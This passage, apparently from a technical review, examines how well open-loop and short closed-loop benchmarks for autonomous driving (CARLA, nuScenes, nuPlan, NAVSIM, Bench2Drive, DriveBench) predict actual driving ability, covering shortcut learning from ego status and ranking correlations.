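The extra 90 hours came from the same few streets, so they added many more images of a car standing still but little variety. Pomerleau's network had a milder version of this problem, as long straight roads made it lose its ability to take bends. A test in Town 1 alone would have suggested that the extra data did no harm.

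Removing the speed input is not a good solution, because a network can't tell from a single image whether it needs to speed up or slow down. Codevilla and colleagues instead kept the input and made the network also estimate the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visible cues such as traffic lights and free space ahead. In the empty Town 2 with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90%, but some cars still got stuck.

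*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) later used a cruder remedy. If the car has not moved for 55 seconds, which is longer than a red light should last, a rule makes it creep forward for 1.5 seconds unless the lidar detects something just in front. This gets the car moving but does not teach the network when to go.

*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) treats the stuck cars as one case of a wider copycat problem, in which a policy learns to repeat the expert's last action. *MOON* (2026) describes a related failure in agents that follow spoken or written directions through a building. After a wrong turn, these agents keep going when they should change course. *MOON* proposes clearing the agent's record of past images when an alarm indicates that something has gone wrong.

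### What the easy towns hid

The first benchmark was unlikely to reveal the stopping failure, because cars there could ignore traffic lights and the early imitation policy had learned from driving that did not include stopping at red lights. The failure became obvious once researchers put waiting at lights back into the training data and gave the network control of the pedals.

Policies also coped with other road users worse than their results on the original benchmark suggested. Codevilla and colleagues thought that this benchmark mostly tested lane keeping and 90-degree turns. In 2019 they introduced a harder one, NoCrash, in which any collision above a set force ends the run as a failure. It uses the same two towns with no, regular or dense traffic. Their best type of network had scored 90% on the hardest original task in Town 2 with new weather. On NoCrash, in the same town and weather,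 it completed 90% of routes with no traffic, 56% with regular traffic and 24% with dense traffic.

The original benchmark was a better guide to how systems ranked than to how often they would succeed in dense traffic. Of the five systems that the researchers ran on both tasks, the same one came first on each and the same one came last, though the three in between changed places. The top system's success rate on the original benchmark was nearly four times its rate in dense traffic.

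Chance could also affect a ranking. When Codevilla and colleagues trained one network twice, changing only the random seed, one copy often ran into other vehicles and the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. If each design was trained only once, a difference between designs could easily have come from the seeds.

In NoCrash, running a red light counted as a failure only if it led to a collision. The network that succeeded on 90% of empty routes had a traffic-light violation rate of 64% on those routes.

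Within two years of CARLA's release, the system in *Learning by Cheating* had a perfect score on the original benchmark. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) first trained a policy that received an exact map of the road, the traffic lights, and nearby vehicles and pedestrians. They then used it to train a second policy that had only a camera. The first policy could supply an action for any position the camera policy got into, including the action it would take if the command were to turn left instead of right. The camera policy succeeded on every run of all four tasks in Town 2 with new weather, and on 85% of NoCrash routes in dense traffic there.

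But these scores dropped when a new version of CARLA changed the graphics and the way pedestrians behave. After Chen and colleagues retrained their system for the new version, its success rate fell from 85% to 39% in dense traffic, and from 100% to 70% even in the empty town. CARLA's own autopilot, which needs no camera because it reads positions directly from the simulator, managed only 59% in the same dense traffic, so some of the failures may come from how the simulated traffic behaves and not from the learned policy. Guan and colleagues similarly warn that scores on Bench2Drive, a newer benchmark that also runs in CARLA, still depend on the kinds of situation that CARLA produces.

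### Longer routes

Chitta and colleagues built a harder test, Longest6, from the six longest available routes in each of six towns. The 36 routes average 1.5 km. They have as much traffic as the simulator allows and include staged dangers, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstacle. The main result is the driving score, the average over all routes of

percentage of the route completed × penalties.

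Each collision with a pedestrian multiplies the route's score by 0.5, each collision with a vehicle by 0.6, each collision with a fixed object by 0.65, and each red light the car runs by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

The system with the best NoCrash results on that version of CARLA scored only 20.5 on Longest6. A camera-only system that Chitta and colleagues built scored 37.3, although it hit other vehicles 3.7 times per kilometre, compared with 1.1 for the NoCrash leader. It ranked higher because it completed 95% of the route distance, compared with 48%, ran far fewer red lights, and hit fewer pedestrians and fixed objects. Heavier penalties for hitting vehicles could have changed the order.

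A car can also improve its score by driving very slowly. *Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving* (2024) reports that leading systems on CARLA's public leaderboard avoided many of the difficult encounters by driving far below the speed limit. On a real street, this would frustrate the drivers behind, and some would try to overtake.

### The 2025 re-test

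In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar again compared prediction error with driving performance, this time on these longer routes. They argued that the 2018 study had tested only steering, in the simplest towns, and had judged driving by a success rate that ignored collisions. Their own policies also controlled the throttle and brake, and they measured the driving score and eight other outcomes, including collisions, running red lights and blocked cars.

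They tested 82 variants of TransFuser, Chitta and colleagues' driving system. The variants differed in the network that processed images, whether they used lidar, and how long they had trained. To get a wider range of driving ability, the researchers also switched off random parts of some networks during driving.

They proposed a new measure, the uncertainty-weighted error. It rests on the idea that a mistake matters more at a moment when the network is unsure, because such moments tend to be rare or difficult. They estimate uncertainty much as Stocco and colleagues did with their miniature car, by switching off random parts of the network, and call the variance of its answers u. The measure is then

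Σ_t β_t × average of (u^γ × error_t),

where each error_t is an ordinary measure such as the squared or absolute error, β_t sets how much that measure counts, and γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. If γ is 1, an error on an image with a variance of 0.04 counts four times as much as the same error on an image with a variance of 0.01.

| Error measure | Correlation with success rate, 2018 | Correlation with driving score, 2025 |
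|---|---|---|
| Left, straight or right | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Thresholded relative error | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error | not tested | 0.69 |
| Uncertainty-weighted error, using several separately trained networks | not tested | 0.80 |

The two best measures from 2018 did worse, and the one that sorts steering into three directions became nearly useless. Aich and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the earlier tests. That is plausible, since a measure based only on steering can't detect a failure to brake. But the towns, the networks and the definition of good driving all changed at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed.

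The new measure's correlation of 0.69 was a modest gain of 0.08 over the best earlier measure. If the 82 variants were independent, the 95% interval around 0.69 would run from about 0.56 to 0.79, which includes the earlier measure's correlation. But the variants are all versions of one system, so they provide less evidence than 82 independent variants would. Because β and γ are adjustable, some of the gain could also disappear on a new set of policies.

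In a further check, the researchers took the uncertainty weights from a single network and applied them to all the others, and the correlation stayed between 0.67 and 0.73. This makes it less likely that the measure works only because they made some of the bad drivers by switching off parts of the networks, which is also how they estimate uncertainty.

Aich and colleagues then tested the uncertainty-weighted error on small real vehicles. Indoors, on a level floor with steady lighting, a robot encountered traffic lights and moving toys. Here the uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with each of the five outcomes they measured. Outdoors, a radio-controlled car drove along a pedestrian walkway with an uneven surface, five turns and three people crossing. On these longer drives, the uncertainty-weighted error best predicted whether the car finished, but the plain average error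 in steering and throttle better predicted the driving score.

The extra calculation did not clearly help outdoors, though both measures still did better than the two that had done best in 2018. Neither vehicle was full-size, and the walkway had no traffic like a city street's. Aich and colleagues leave tests of full-size vehicles in city traffic to future work.

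## Recorded drives: planning tests that can be passed without looking

In CARLA, researchers who doubted that prediction error reflected driving ability could let the policy drive. A recording of a real street does not allow this, but much of the research on planning from real camera images has still relied on open-loop scores from one collection of recordings, nuScenes.

### How nuScenes came to score planning

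nuScenes contains 1,000 clips of 20 seconds each, which cars with cameras and lidar recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. Labels give the positions of vehicles and pedestrians every half second. Researchers first used the clips mainly to test perception. Later they wanted to know whether better perception led to better plans, and the clips already held both the images and the path that the human driver took next.

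In the usual test, the planner receives the images from one moment and proposes six positions for the ego vehicle, one every half second for the next three seconds. The main score is the average displacement error, which papers on nuScenes call the L2 error. A second score measures collisions. The test places a car-sized box at each planned position and checks whether it overlaps any labelled vehicles or pedestrians.

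Most planners also receive a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) explains that this command comes from the recording. The command is to turn if the recorded car moves more than two metres sideways within the next three seconds. The command therefore reveals roughly when the human turned, which a real navigation system couldn't know.

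According to *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024), the code for two well-known planners, ST-P3 and VAD, computes the scores differently from the code for a third, UniAD. One method averages the errors up to a given time, and the other takes only the error at that time. If a planned path drifts 10 centimetres further from the human's every half second, it is 60 centimetres off after three seconds, but its average error is 35 centimetres.

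Most of the driving is also easy. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the data. The command is to go straight in 87% of the evaluation samples. A rule that ignores the images and continues straight at the current speed had an average error of 0.83 metres, compared with 1.03 metres for UniAD when it relied on its cameras alone.

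### A planner with no cameras

Zhai and colleagues built a small network that received 21 numbers and no images. Twelve gave the car's position and heading at four recent moments, six gave its current velocity and acceleration, and three encoded the command. The network had two hidden layers of 512 units and learned to predict the path the human driver took.

The small network's average error was 0.29 metres. The best camera-based planner in the comparison, VAD, which also received data on the car's own motion, had an error of 0.37 metres. With only the recent positions and headings, the small network's error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced this to 0.49 metres, then velocity to 0.35 and the command to 0.29. UniAD's published error was 1.03 metres, but part of the gap between it and the small network probably comes from different ways of computing the score.

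The small network had a slightly higher collision rate than VAD, 0.19% against 0.14%. The difference, which Zhai and colleagues see as an advantage of perception, amounts to two or three samples out of 4,819. The collision check is too crude to measure such a small difference reliably. It marks obstacles on a grid of half-metre squares, and on this grid about 2% of the human drivers' own paths count as collisions, although the drivers hit nothing.

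Zhai and colleagues built their network to test the scores, and they call it an "impractical toy" that could not drive a real car. Its results showed that a planner can get an excellent distance score on nuScenes without any information about the road or traffic.

### Blank images and false speeds

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment after removing the past positions from the network's inputs, because a human driver had produced them and they might give away the answer. The remaining inputs were the command and the ego status (the car's own speed, acceleration and steering). They then scored several planners with the same code and a finer grid, and added a measure of how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road.

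| Planner | Average distance from human's path | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego status and command, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD, cameras without ego status | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras with ego status | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras without ego status | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
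| UniAD, cameras with ego status | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |

The camera planners matched the network without cameras on distance and collisions only when they too received ego status. The released versions of UniAD and VAD, which had errors of 0.66 and 0.72 metres, both used ego status when building their top-down picture of the surroundings. Earlier comparisons had often overlooked this.

Cameras did help planners stay on the road. UniAD crossed the road edge about half as often as the network without cameras, but the two standard scores did not reflect this benefit.

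Li and colleagues then altered the camera images given to the version of VAD that planned with ego status. Artificial snow, fog, glare or rain raised its error from 0.37 metres to about 0.45 and slightly lowered its collision rate. With completely blank images, VAD detected no objects, but its error was still only 0.46 metres, and its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%. Without ego status, VAD relied on its cameras, and blank images raised its error from 1.25 to 4.33 metres.

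False speeds did far more damage. When Li and colleagues gave VAD half the car's true speed, its error rose to 3.19 metres, and a speed of zero raised it to 6.16 metres. Some of this is reasonable, because a planner should take its speed into account. But the errors are almost exactly what they would be if VAD relied entirely on the false speed, so the images apparently did almost nothing to correct it. If a car is travelling at 5.1 metres per second and the planner moves it at half that speed, the planned positions fall short by an average of 1.9 metres over the first second, 3.2 metres over two seconds and 4.5 metres over three. The measured errors at half speed were 1.95, 3.20 and 4.41 metres.

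Ego status is a shortcut on nuScenes. A car that has been going straight at a steady speed usually continues to do so for three more seconds, so a planner can score well by extending the car's current motion. The cars that stayed stopped in CARLA had learned a similar shortcut from their own speed, but researchers could see them fail in the simulator.

The shortage of turns can also reverse a ranking. Li and colleagues trained two versions of a simple camera planner, only one of which learned to recognise lane and road markings. That version had more collisions than the other on straight roads (0.91% against 0.40%) but fewer in turns (0.78% against 2.25%). It looked worse overall because turns were only 13% of the samples. If the two results are weighted by the share of straight roads and turns, as Pearl and Bareinboim suggest, it would have fewer collisions overall when turns made up more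 than about 26% of the samples. That threshold is rough because the data contained fewer than 700 turning samples.

Developers can also improve one score while worsening a fault that it does not measure. UniAD has an optional final step that moves planned paths away from other vehicles. This step reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51%, but road-edge crossings rose from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### Making the network drive

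The network without cameras fails badly in closed loop on Bench2Drive, which has 220 simulated routes, each about 150 metres long. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that the network completed none of the routes successfully and had a driving score of 18.05. The best system in the same comparison succeeded on 72% of the routes and scored 86.97.

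For a second closed-loop test, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025, *DriveE2E*) recorded traffic at 15 junctions in Beijing with roadside cameras, rebuilt the junctions in CARLA and replayed the traffic around a car that the planner controlled. The other vehicles did not react to this car. The network without cameras succeeded in 1% of scenes, VAD in 35% and UniAD in 47%.

Here the open-loop test also showed the network's weakness. Its average error was 8.36 metres, compared with 0.89 for VAD and 1.08 for UniAD. Yu and colleagues conclude that open-loop scores are still useful if the scenes are varied and difficult enough.

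Their result without cameras only weakly supports this conclusion, because the network's error after one second was suspiciously large, at 4.98 metres. A rule that continues at the previous speed is only 4 metres off after a second even if the car brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared, so difficult junctions alone can't explain the average error. The network may have had a problem with its training or inputs.

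The other planners provide somewhat better evidence. Across the five main types that Yu and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between open-loop accuracy and driving score was 0.7. The two worst drivers also ranked lowest on the open-loop test, but UniAD, the best driver, ranked only third on it, and VAD ranked first.

### Forecasting a driver and driving a car

On nuPlan, a much larger collection of recordings, the planners that best forecast the human driver's path were often among the worst at driving. nuPlan contains 1,300 hours of driving and a simulator that can replay it in 15-second scenarios. It gives planners a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users, so it does not test perception.

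*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on both of nuPlan's tests. The open-loop test scores how well a planner forecasts the human driver's path over eight seconds. The closed-loop test has the planner drive and scores it on avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving comfortably.

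One of the planners followed a rule from 2000, the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM. It keeps the car on the centreline of a lane and sets

acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²).

Here, v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* is the safety margin. The constant a limits acceleration, and δ controls how sharply the car stops accelerating as it nears its target speed. As an example, let a = 1 metre per second squared, v₀ = 15 metres per second, δ = 4 and s* = 10 metres. A car doing 10 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres accelerates at 0.55 metres per second squared. At the same speed with a gap of 10 metres, it slows at 0.20 metres per second squared.

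In the closed-loop scores below, the other vehicles react to the car by following IDM themselves. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned, given only the centreline and its own motion) | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed (extended version of IDM) | 42 | 92 |
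| IDM | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with learned corrections) | 84 | 92 |

Without the hybrid, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.77. IDM had the worst open-loop score but drove better than every purely learned planner.

Dauner and colleagues illustrate this with one scenario. IDM drives without trouble in a different lane from the human's, so it scores badly in the open-loop test and well in the closed-loop test. PDM-Open forecasts the human's lane correctly, but when it has to drive, its errors compound until it leaves the road.

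Changes that improve forecasting can also make the driving worse. Reducing IDM's maximum acceleration to a tenth of its normal value raised its open-loop score from 38 to 48 but lowered its closed-loop score from 77 to 54. Giving a version of PDM-Open without the centreline two seconds of past motion raised its open-loop score from 69 to 72 but lowered its closed-loop score from 51 to 38. This again suggests that relying on the car's past motion can make a planner forecast better but drive worse.

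Another difference between the tests is that the simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, while the open-loop score covers eight. The hybrid planner, PDM-Hybrid, takes advantage of this by keeping the first two seconds of PDM-Closed's plan and adjusting the rest with a learned network. This raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

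These results do not show that rules are better than learning on real roads. PDM-Closed simulates 15 candidate plans and chooses among them with a formula much like the one the benchmark uses for scoring. It also needs exact positions for everything around it and can't change lanes. The closed-loop score has problems too. Replaying the human's actual path scored 80 with reactive traffic, 12 points below PDM-Closed, partly because the simulator's controller sometimes drifts off the path it receives. But Dauner and colleagues do show that how well a planner predicts a driver's next eight seconds is a poor guide to how well it drives, even on real recordings and with perfect perception.

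### Answering questions about a missing picture

Some developers want cars to use vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, so that the cars can explain their decisions. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) checked whether such models base their answers on what the cameras show. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 20,498 questions about perception, prediction, planning and the car's own behaviour. They tested 12 models on normal images, images with 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, blur and camera failure, and completely black images.

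The questions came from an earlier set based on nuScenes and kept its bias towards driving straight. "Going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the ego vehicle's next move. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers before testing the models.

Removing the images made little difference to some models. On multiple-choice perception questions, where guessing would give about 33%, GPT-4o answered 59.0% correctly with images and 59.5% without. Seven models beat guessing with images, and four of them stayed within 2.5 percentage points of their original accuracy when the images were black. The other three lost between 20 and 37 points, so they depended on the images. People answered 93.3% correctly with normal images, and their accuracy dropped sharply when the images were corrupted.

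Questions often name the camera and give an object's position in the image, which can help a model guess how the object is moving. On open-ended questions, general advice such as keeping a safe distance can also earn high marks, because it is sensible on almost any street. Another language model graded these answers, and GPT-4o's planning answers scored 75.75 out of 100 with normal images and 73.21 without images.

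Some of the unchanged scores are weaker evidence. GPT-4o answered 25.5% of the behaviour questions correctly with images, which is about what guessing would achieve, so removing the images could not be expected to lower its accuracy.

When a question mentioned the corruption, many models became less accurate, and some replied that they could not tell what an object was doing. In a car, admitting this would be better than guessing confidently, but the accuracy score counts it as a mistake. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures do not describe newer ones. Researchers can still test newer models the way Li and colleagues tested planners, by removing the input that a system is supposed to need and seeing whether its score falls.

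### What open-loop scores can support

The case for open-loop tests is partly practical. They use real camera images and traffic, whereas a simulator has to imitate both, and Li and colleagues point out that complex traffic is hard to simulate faithfully. Open-loop tests also test every planner on the same recorded moments, so other groups can easily repeat a comparison, and chance differences in traffic don't affect the result.

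The scores do support claims about forecasting. If one network predicts the next three seconds of human driving more accurately than another on the same samples, with the same inputs and code, it is the better forecaster of that kind of driving. Open-loop tests can also show whether a planner uses its cameras, provided the researchers compare it with a network that has no cameras, test it with blanked images, and report turns separately. A very large error at short range can reveal a broken system.

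A claim that one planner drives better than another needs more evidence. A planner may get a low error from the car's own motion, and a high error may only mean that it chose a different lane. The distance score and the collision check can't show how often a car would crash, because the recording doesn't change in response to the plan. A later benchmark, NAVSIM, is meant to fix some of these faults while still using recorded drives.

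Papers from 2026 still report these scores. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, a conference paper by Tang, Feng and colleagues, uses distance and collisions on nuScenes as its main measures. To reduce their planner's dependence on ego status, they had one branch work from the scene without it and another work mainly from the car's motion. The planner's average error was 0.47 metres, compared with 0.61 for VAD. They call this the state of the art, but their comparison leaves out the network without cameras, which had an error of 0.35 metres in Li and colleagues' test.

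Tang and colleagues also respond to the criticisms by reporting turns separately, falsifying the speed and testing their planner in closed loop. With a false speed of zero, their planner's error rose to 4.08 metres and VAD's to 5.54, so their planner depended on ego status less than VAD did, but still heavily. On Bench2Drive, it succeeded on 19.2% of routes and VAD on 16.9%, a difference of about five routes out of 220, which could easily be due to chance.

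Two other recent papers report both kinds of score on Bench2Drive. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) does so for a system whose designers randomly hid half of the ego-status inputs during training, and *MAPLE* (2026) does so for a range of planners. In *MAPLE*, HiP-AD had the smallest error, 0.69 metres, and the highest driving score among planners with both figures, 86.8. But ThinkTwice had a smaller error than DriveAdapter, 0.95 metres against 1.01, and a slightly lower driving score, 62.4 against 64.2.

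## Short tests built to predict longer drives: NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

A distance score on nuScenes measures how far a planned path lies from the human driver's, but not what would happen if the car followed it. Two benchmarks from 2024 are meant to test this with short drives. NAVSIM calculates where a plan would take the car over four seconds of a real recording, and Bench2Drive has the policy drive about 150 metres in the CARLA simulator. Researchers hope that these short tests predict performance on longer drives, but so far they have mostly checked one simplified test against another.

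### Four seconds among recorded cars

NAVSIM takes its scenes from nuPlan's recordings. The planner receives real camera images, lidar readings if it uses them, the car's speed and acceleration, and a command to turn or go straight. It then commits to a path for the next four seconds and gets no new images during that time. A simple simulator moves a car-sized box along this path in steps of a tenth of a second, while the other road users repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the car does.

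*NAVSIM* (2024) scores each scene with a formula called the PDM score:

score = collision × road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12.

The collision term is 0 if the car causes a crash with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a fixed object, and 1 otherwise. The road term is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. Progress compares how far the car gets with an estimate of how far it could safely have gone. The time-to-collision term is 0 if the car would soon hit something at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise. Comfort depends on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

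A smooth, safe plan scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92, if it makes 80% of the possible progress. The same plan would score 0.5 if it followed the car ahead too closely, and 0 if it hit a cyclist. A car that stays stopped and hits nothing can still score 7/12, or 0.58, so the formula penalizes excessive caution fairly lightly.

NAVSIM also removed the kind of easy scenes that had made nuScenes misleading. On the unfiltered recordings, a rule that keeps the car's speed and heading constant scored 79 out of 100, against 91 for the human drivers. NAVSIM dropped every scene where this rule scored above 80. It also dropped every scene where the human's path scored below 80, which often meant the labels were wrong. It took the navigation command from the map, so the command no longer revealed when the human had turned.

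On the standard test scenes, the constant-speed rule scored 20.6 and humans scored 94.8. A network that received only the car's motion and the command scored 65.6, well behind UniAD at 83.4 and TransFuser at 84.0. On nuScenes, a similar network without cameras had matched the camera planners. The difference between UniAD and TransFuser means little, because TransFuser's score ranged from 83.3 to 84.4 across training runs with different random seeds.

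*NAVSIM* tested whether its four-second test predicts longer drives by running 151 planners in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator for 15 seconds at a time. NAVSIM's score tracked the closed-loop results better than nuPlan's own open-loop score did for each of the five types of planner. Some of this agreement comes from NAVSIM's formula being a reworked version of nuPlan's closed-loop score. The agreement was closer when the simulated drives lasted only four seconds. *NAVSIM* warns that a high score doesn't guarantee good closed-loop driving, because the test leaves out compounding error and the reactions of other drivers.

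### Restarting the planner off course

NAVSIM's second version, described in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025), adds a test of recovery. The planner first makes a four-second plan from a real scene, as before. It then makes further plans from synthetic scenes that start four seconds later, at positions around the one the human driver reached. These positions are up to two metres to either side and at five-metre intervals along the road.

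The researchers prepare the images for these positions in advance, with a technique that rebuilds a recorded street as a cloud of soft coloured blobs and draws it from new viewpoints. Other vehicles now follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so they can brake for the car being tested. The extended score also covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping, and it doesn't count a violation if the human driver committed it too.

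A planner's results count most for the synthetic positions closest to where its own first plan ended. If d is the distance in metres between the two, a position has the weight

w = exp(−d² / 0.2).

A synthetic start half a metre from the end of the plan therefore counts 29% as much as one exactly there, and a start one metre away counts less than 1% as much. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by the weighted average of the second-stage scores. If a planner scores 0.9 in the first stage, then 0.8 from a start exactly where its plan ended and 0.2 from a start half a metre away, the weighted average is 0.67 and the final score is 0.60.

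To check the method, Cao and colleagues compared its scores for 83 planners with the same planners' scores on eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan. The correlation was 0.89, against 0.83 for the best test without restarts, so the method accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with about 70%. The improvement is useful but modest, and the 83 planners were variants of only five types.

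These planners received exact positions instead of images, so the correlation supports the restarts but doesn't test the synthetic pictures. A separate check of the pictures used a camera planner trained only on real images. It scored 62.3 on the original images, 61.0 on synthetic copies of the same views and 44.2 on synthetic views from the off-course positions. It recognised roads and vehicles almost equally well in both synthetic sets, so the large drop probably came from the unfamiliar positions rather than poor image quality.

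It is much harder to score well on the new version without camera input. On its leaderboard in March 2026, the network without cameras scored 14.1, barely above the constant-speed rule at 11.4, while the best camera planner scored 54.5. The leaderboard also uses harder scenes, so the restarts may not account for all of the change. Cao and colleagues do not claim that their scores correlate with the performance of real vehicles.

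### Why Bench2Drive's routes are short

Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop test with 220 routes, each containing one safety-critical situation, according to *iPad* (2025). Its driving score works much like Longest6's. A separate success rate is the share of routes the car completes without any violation.

*AdaWM* (2025) contrasts these routes with the 7 to 10 km routes of a CARLA leaderboard, which are hard to finish without errors. On long routes, the penalties multiply until almost nothing remains. Suppose a car always finishes but hits another vehicle once per kilometre on average, at random. Each collision multiplies its score by 0.6, so its expected score over L kilometres is

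100 × exp(−0.4L).

The resulting score is 94 on a 150-metre route and 2 on a 10 km route. Short routes are therefore better for comparing weak systems, which would all score close to zero on long ones. But it is hard to tell from a score of 94 that this car would crash about ten times in 10 km.

### Eight planners on both tests

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for eight planners scored on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. It uses the first version of NAVSIM's score.

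| Planner | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM place | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive place | Squared difference in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.02 | 2 | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.15 | 1 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.77 | 5 | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.15 | 3 | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.86 | 4 | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.71 | 6 | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 59.95 | 7 | 0 |
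| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.81 | 8 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 8 / (8 × 63) = 0.90.

Both tests put 25 of the 28 pairs of planners in the same order. This agreement is far stronger than any found with distance error, and it would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.002).

With only eight planners, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. Much of the agreement also comes from the three weakest planners, which finish in the same order on both tests. Among the five with the highest NAVSIM scores, ρ is only 0.6, and the top planner on NAVSIM is not the top planner on the other test. NAVSIM is therefore less useful for choosing between good planners than a developer might expect from the 0.90 correlation.

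The closed-loop ranking is also uncertain. WoTE and Hydra-MDP are less than two points apart, and the same model's driving score can vary by about five points from run to run.

The numbers also come from different papers, which may have tested different versions of a planner. Wang and colleagues tried to match the versions and left out planners whose setups clearly differed. But NAVSIM's leaderboard lists a version of Hydra-MDP at 91.3, compared with 86.5 in the table. Using the higher score would lower ρ to 0.71, though that version may not be the one that drove in Bench2Drive. Even well-matched scores can come from two separate networks. For UniAD, researchers trained one network on real recordings for NAVSIM and another on simulated drives for Bench2Drive. The comparison is therefore mainly between designs, and is weaker evidence of whether a particular trained network will drive well.

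Wang and colleagues compared plain distance error with driving score for seven planners, scoring the driving under stricter rules. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but the ranks in their data give 1 − 6 × 64 / (7 × 48), or about −0.14. If distance error predicted driving score well, the correlation would be close to −1, and neither value is statistically significant. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

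None of these results comes from driving on a real road. NAVSIM uses real images, but other drivers don't react to what the tested car does. Bench2Drive includes those reactions, but its images and traffic are artificial. As the earlier comparison of human drivers showed, two simulators can agree closely with each other and still predict real driving poorly.

The correlation may also weaken as developers train their models to score well on the test. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers now use NAVSIM's scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. PilotNet's simulator became a poor predictor of road performance in much the same way.

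### Why SafeDrive falls

SafeDrive changes rank the most, falling from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. It has the best scores of the eight for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision. Wang and colleagues think that it drives too cautiously. In a four-second test, a planner that hangs back loses only a little progress. On a longer drive, it may miss a gap or a green light, fall further behind while it waits, and run out of time. Because NAVSIM replays its traffic, a car also never loses points there for failing to negotiate its way through.

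They support this by correlating each part of NAVSIM's score with the driving score. Progress had the highest rank correlation, 0.83, and collision avoidance had the lowest, 0.45. But the collision scores barely distinguished the planners, ranging only from 97.8 to 99.5, so the low correlation does not mean that avoiding collisions is unimportant.

I find the explanation plausible but not well supported. SafeDrive's progress score was the third highest of the eight, above those of VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both overtook it on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues also blame penalties for driving too slowly, but they say that under the scoring rules used for these eight results, slow driving is reported separately and the time limit is relaxed. SafeDrive could still have lost points by getting stuck. They do not list what went wrong on each route, which would settle the question.

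Driving faster can lower a planner's Bench2Drive score. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that one trained system scored 74.29, with a 49% success rate, when it chose the middle of the range of speeds it judged safe. When the same system chose the fastest speed in that range, it scored 69.53 and its success rate fell to 40%. Two planners with equally good perception and prediction could therefore rank differently because their developers chose different speeds.

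### One family of models at Waymo

The robotaxi company Waymo has better evidence that open-loop and closed-loop results can improve together. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of the same design, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of human driving. The models learned to predict how several road users would move from a description of the road, the traffic lights and nearby road users.

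The open-loop measure was the training loss, which is small when a model gives a high probability to what actually happened. As the researchers spent more computing power on training, the loss fell along a smooth curve. They then gave models from the series a short extra training in following a route and had them drive in simulated scenes of 30 seconds. The number of failures fell in a similar way,

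failures = a × C^b + K,

where C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, and K is the number of failures that more computing power would not remove.

To keep driving style from distorting the comparison, Baniodeh and colleagues made the models about equally assertive. Every tenth of a second, each model generated 128 possible paths, and a formula chose one close to the average of the rest, with a preference for making progress that the researchers set separately for each model. This makes the result more convincing than a comparison of published planners, where nobody has matched the speeds.

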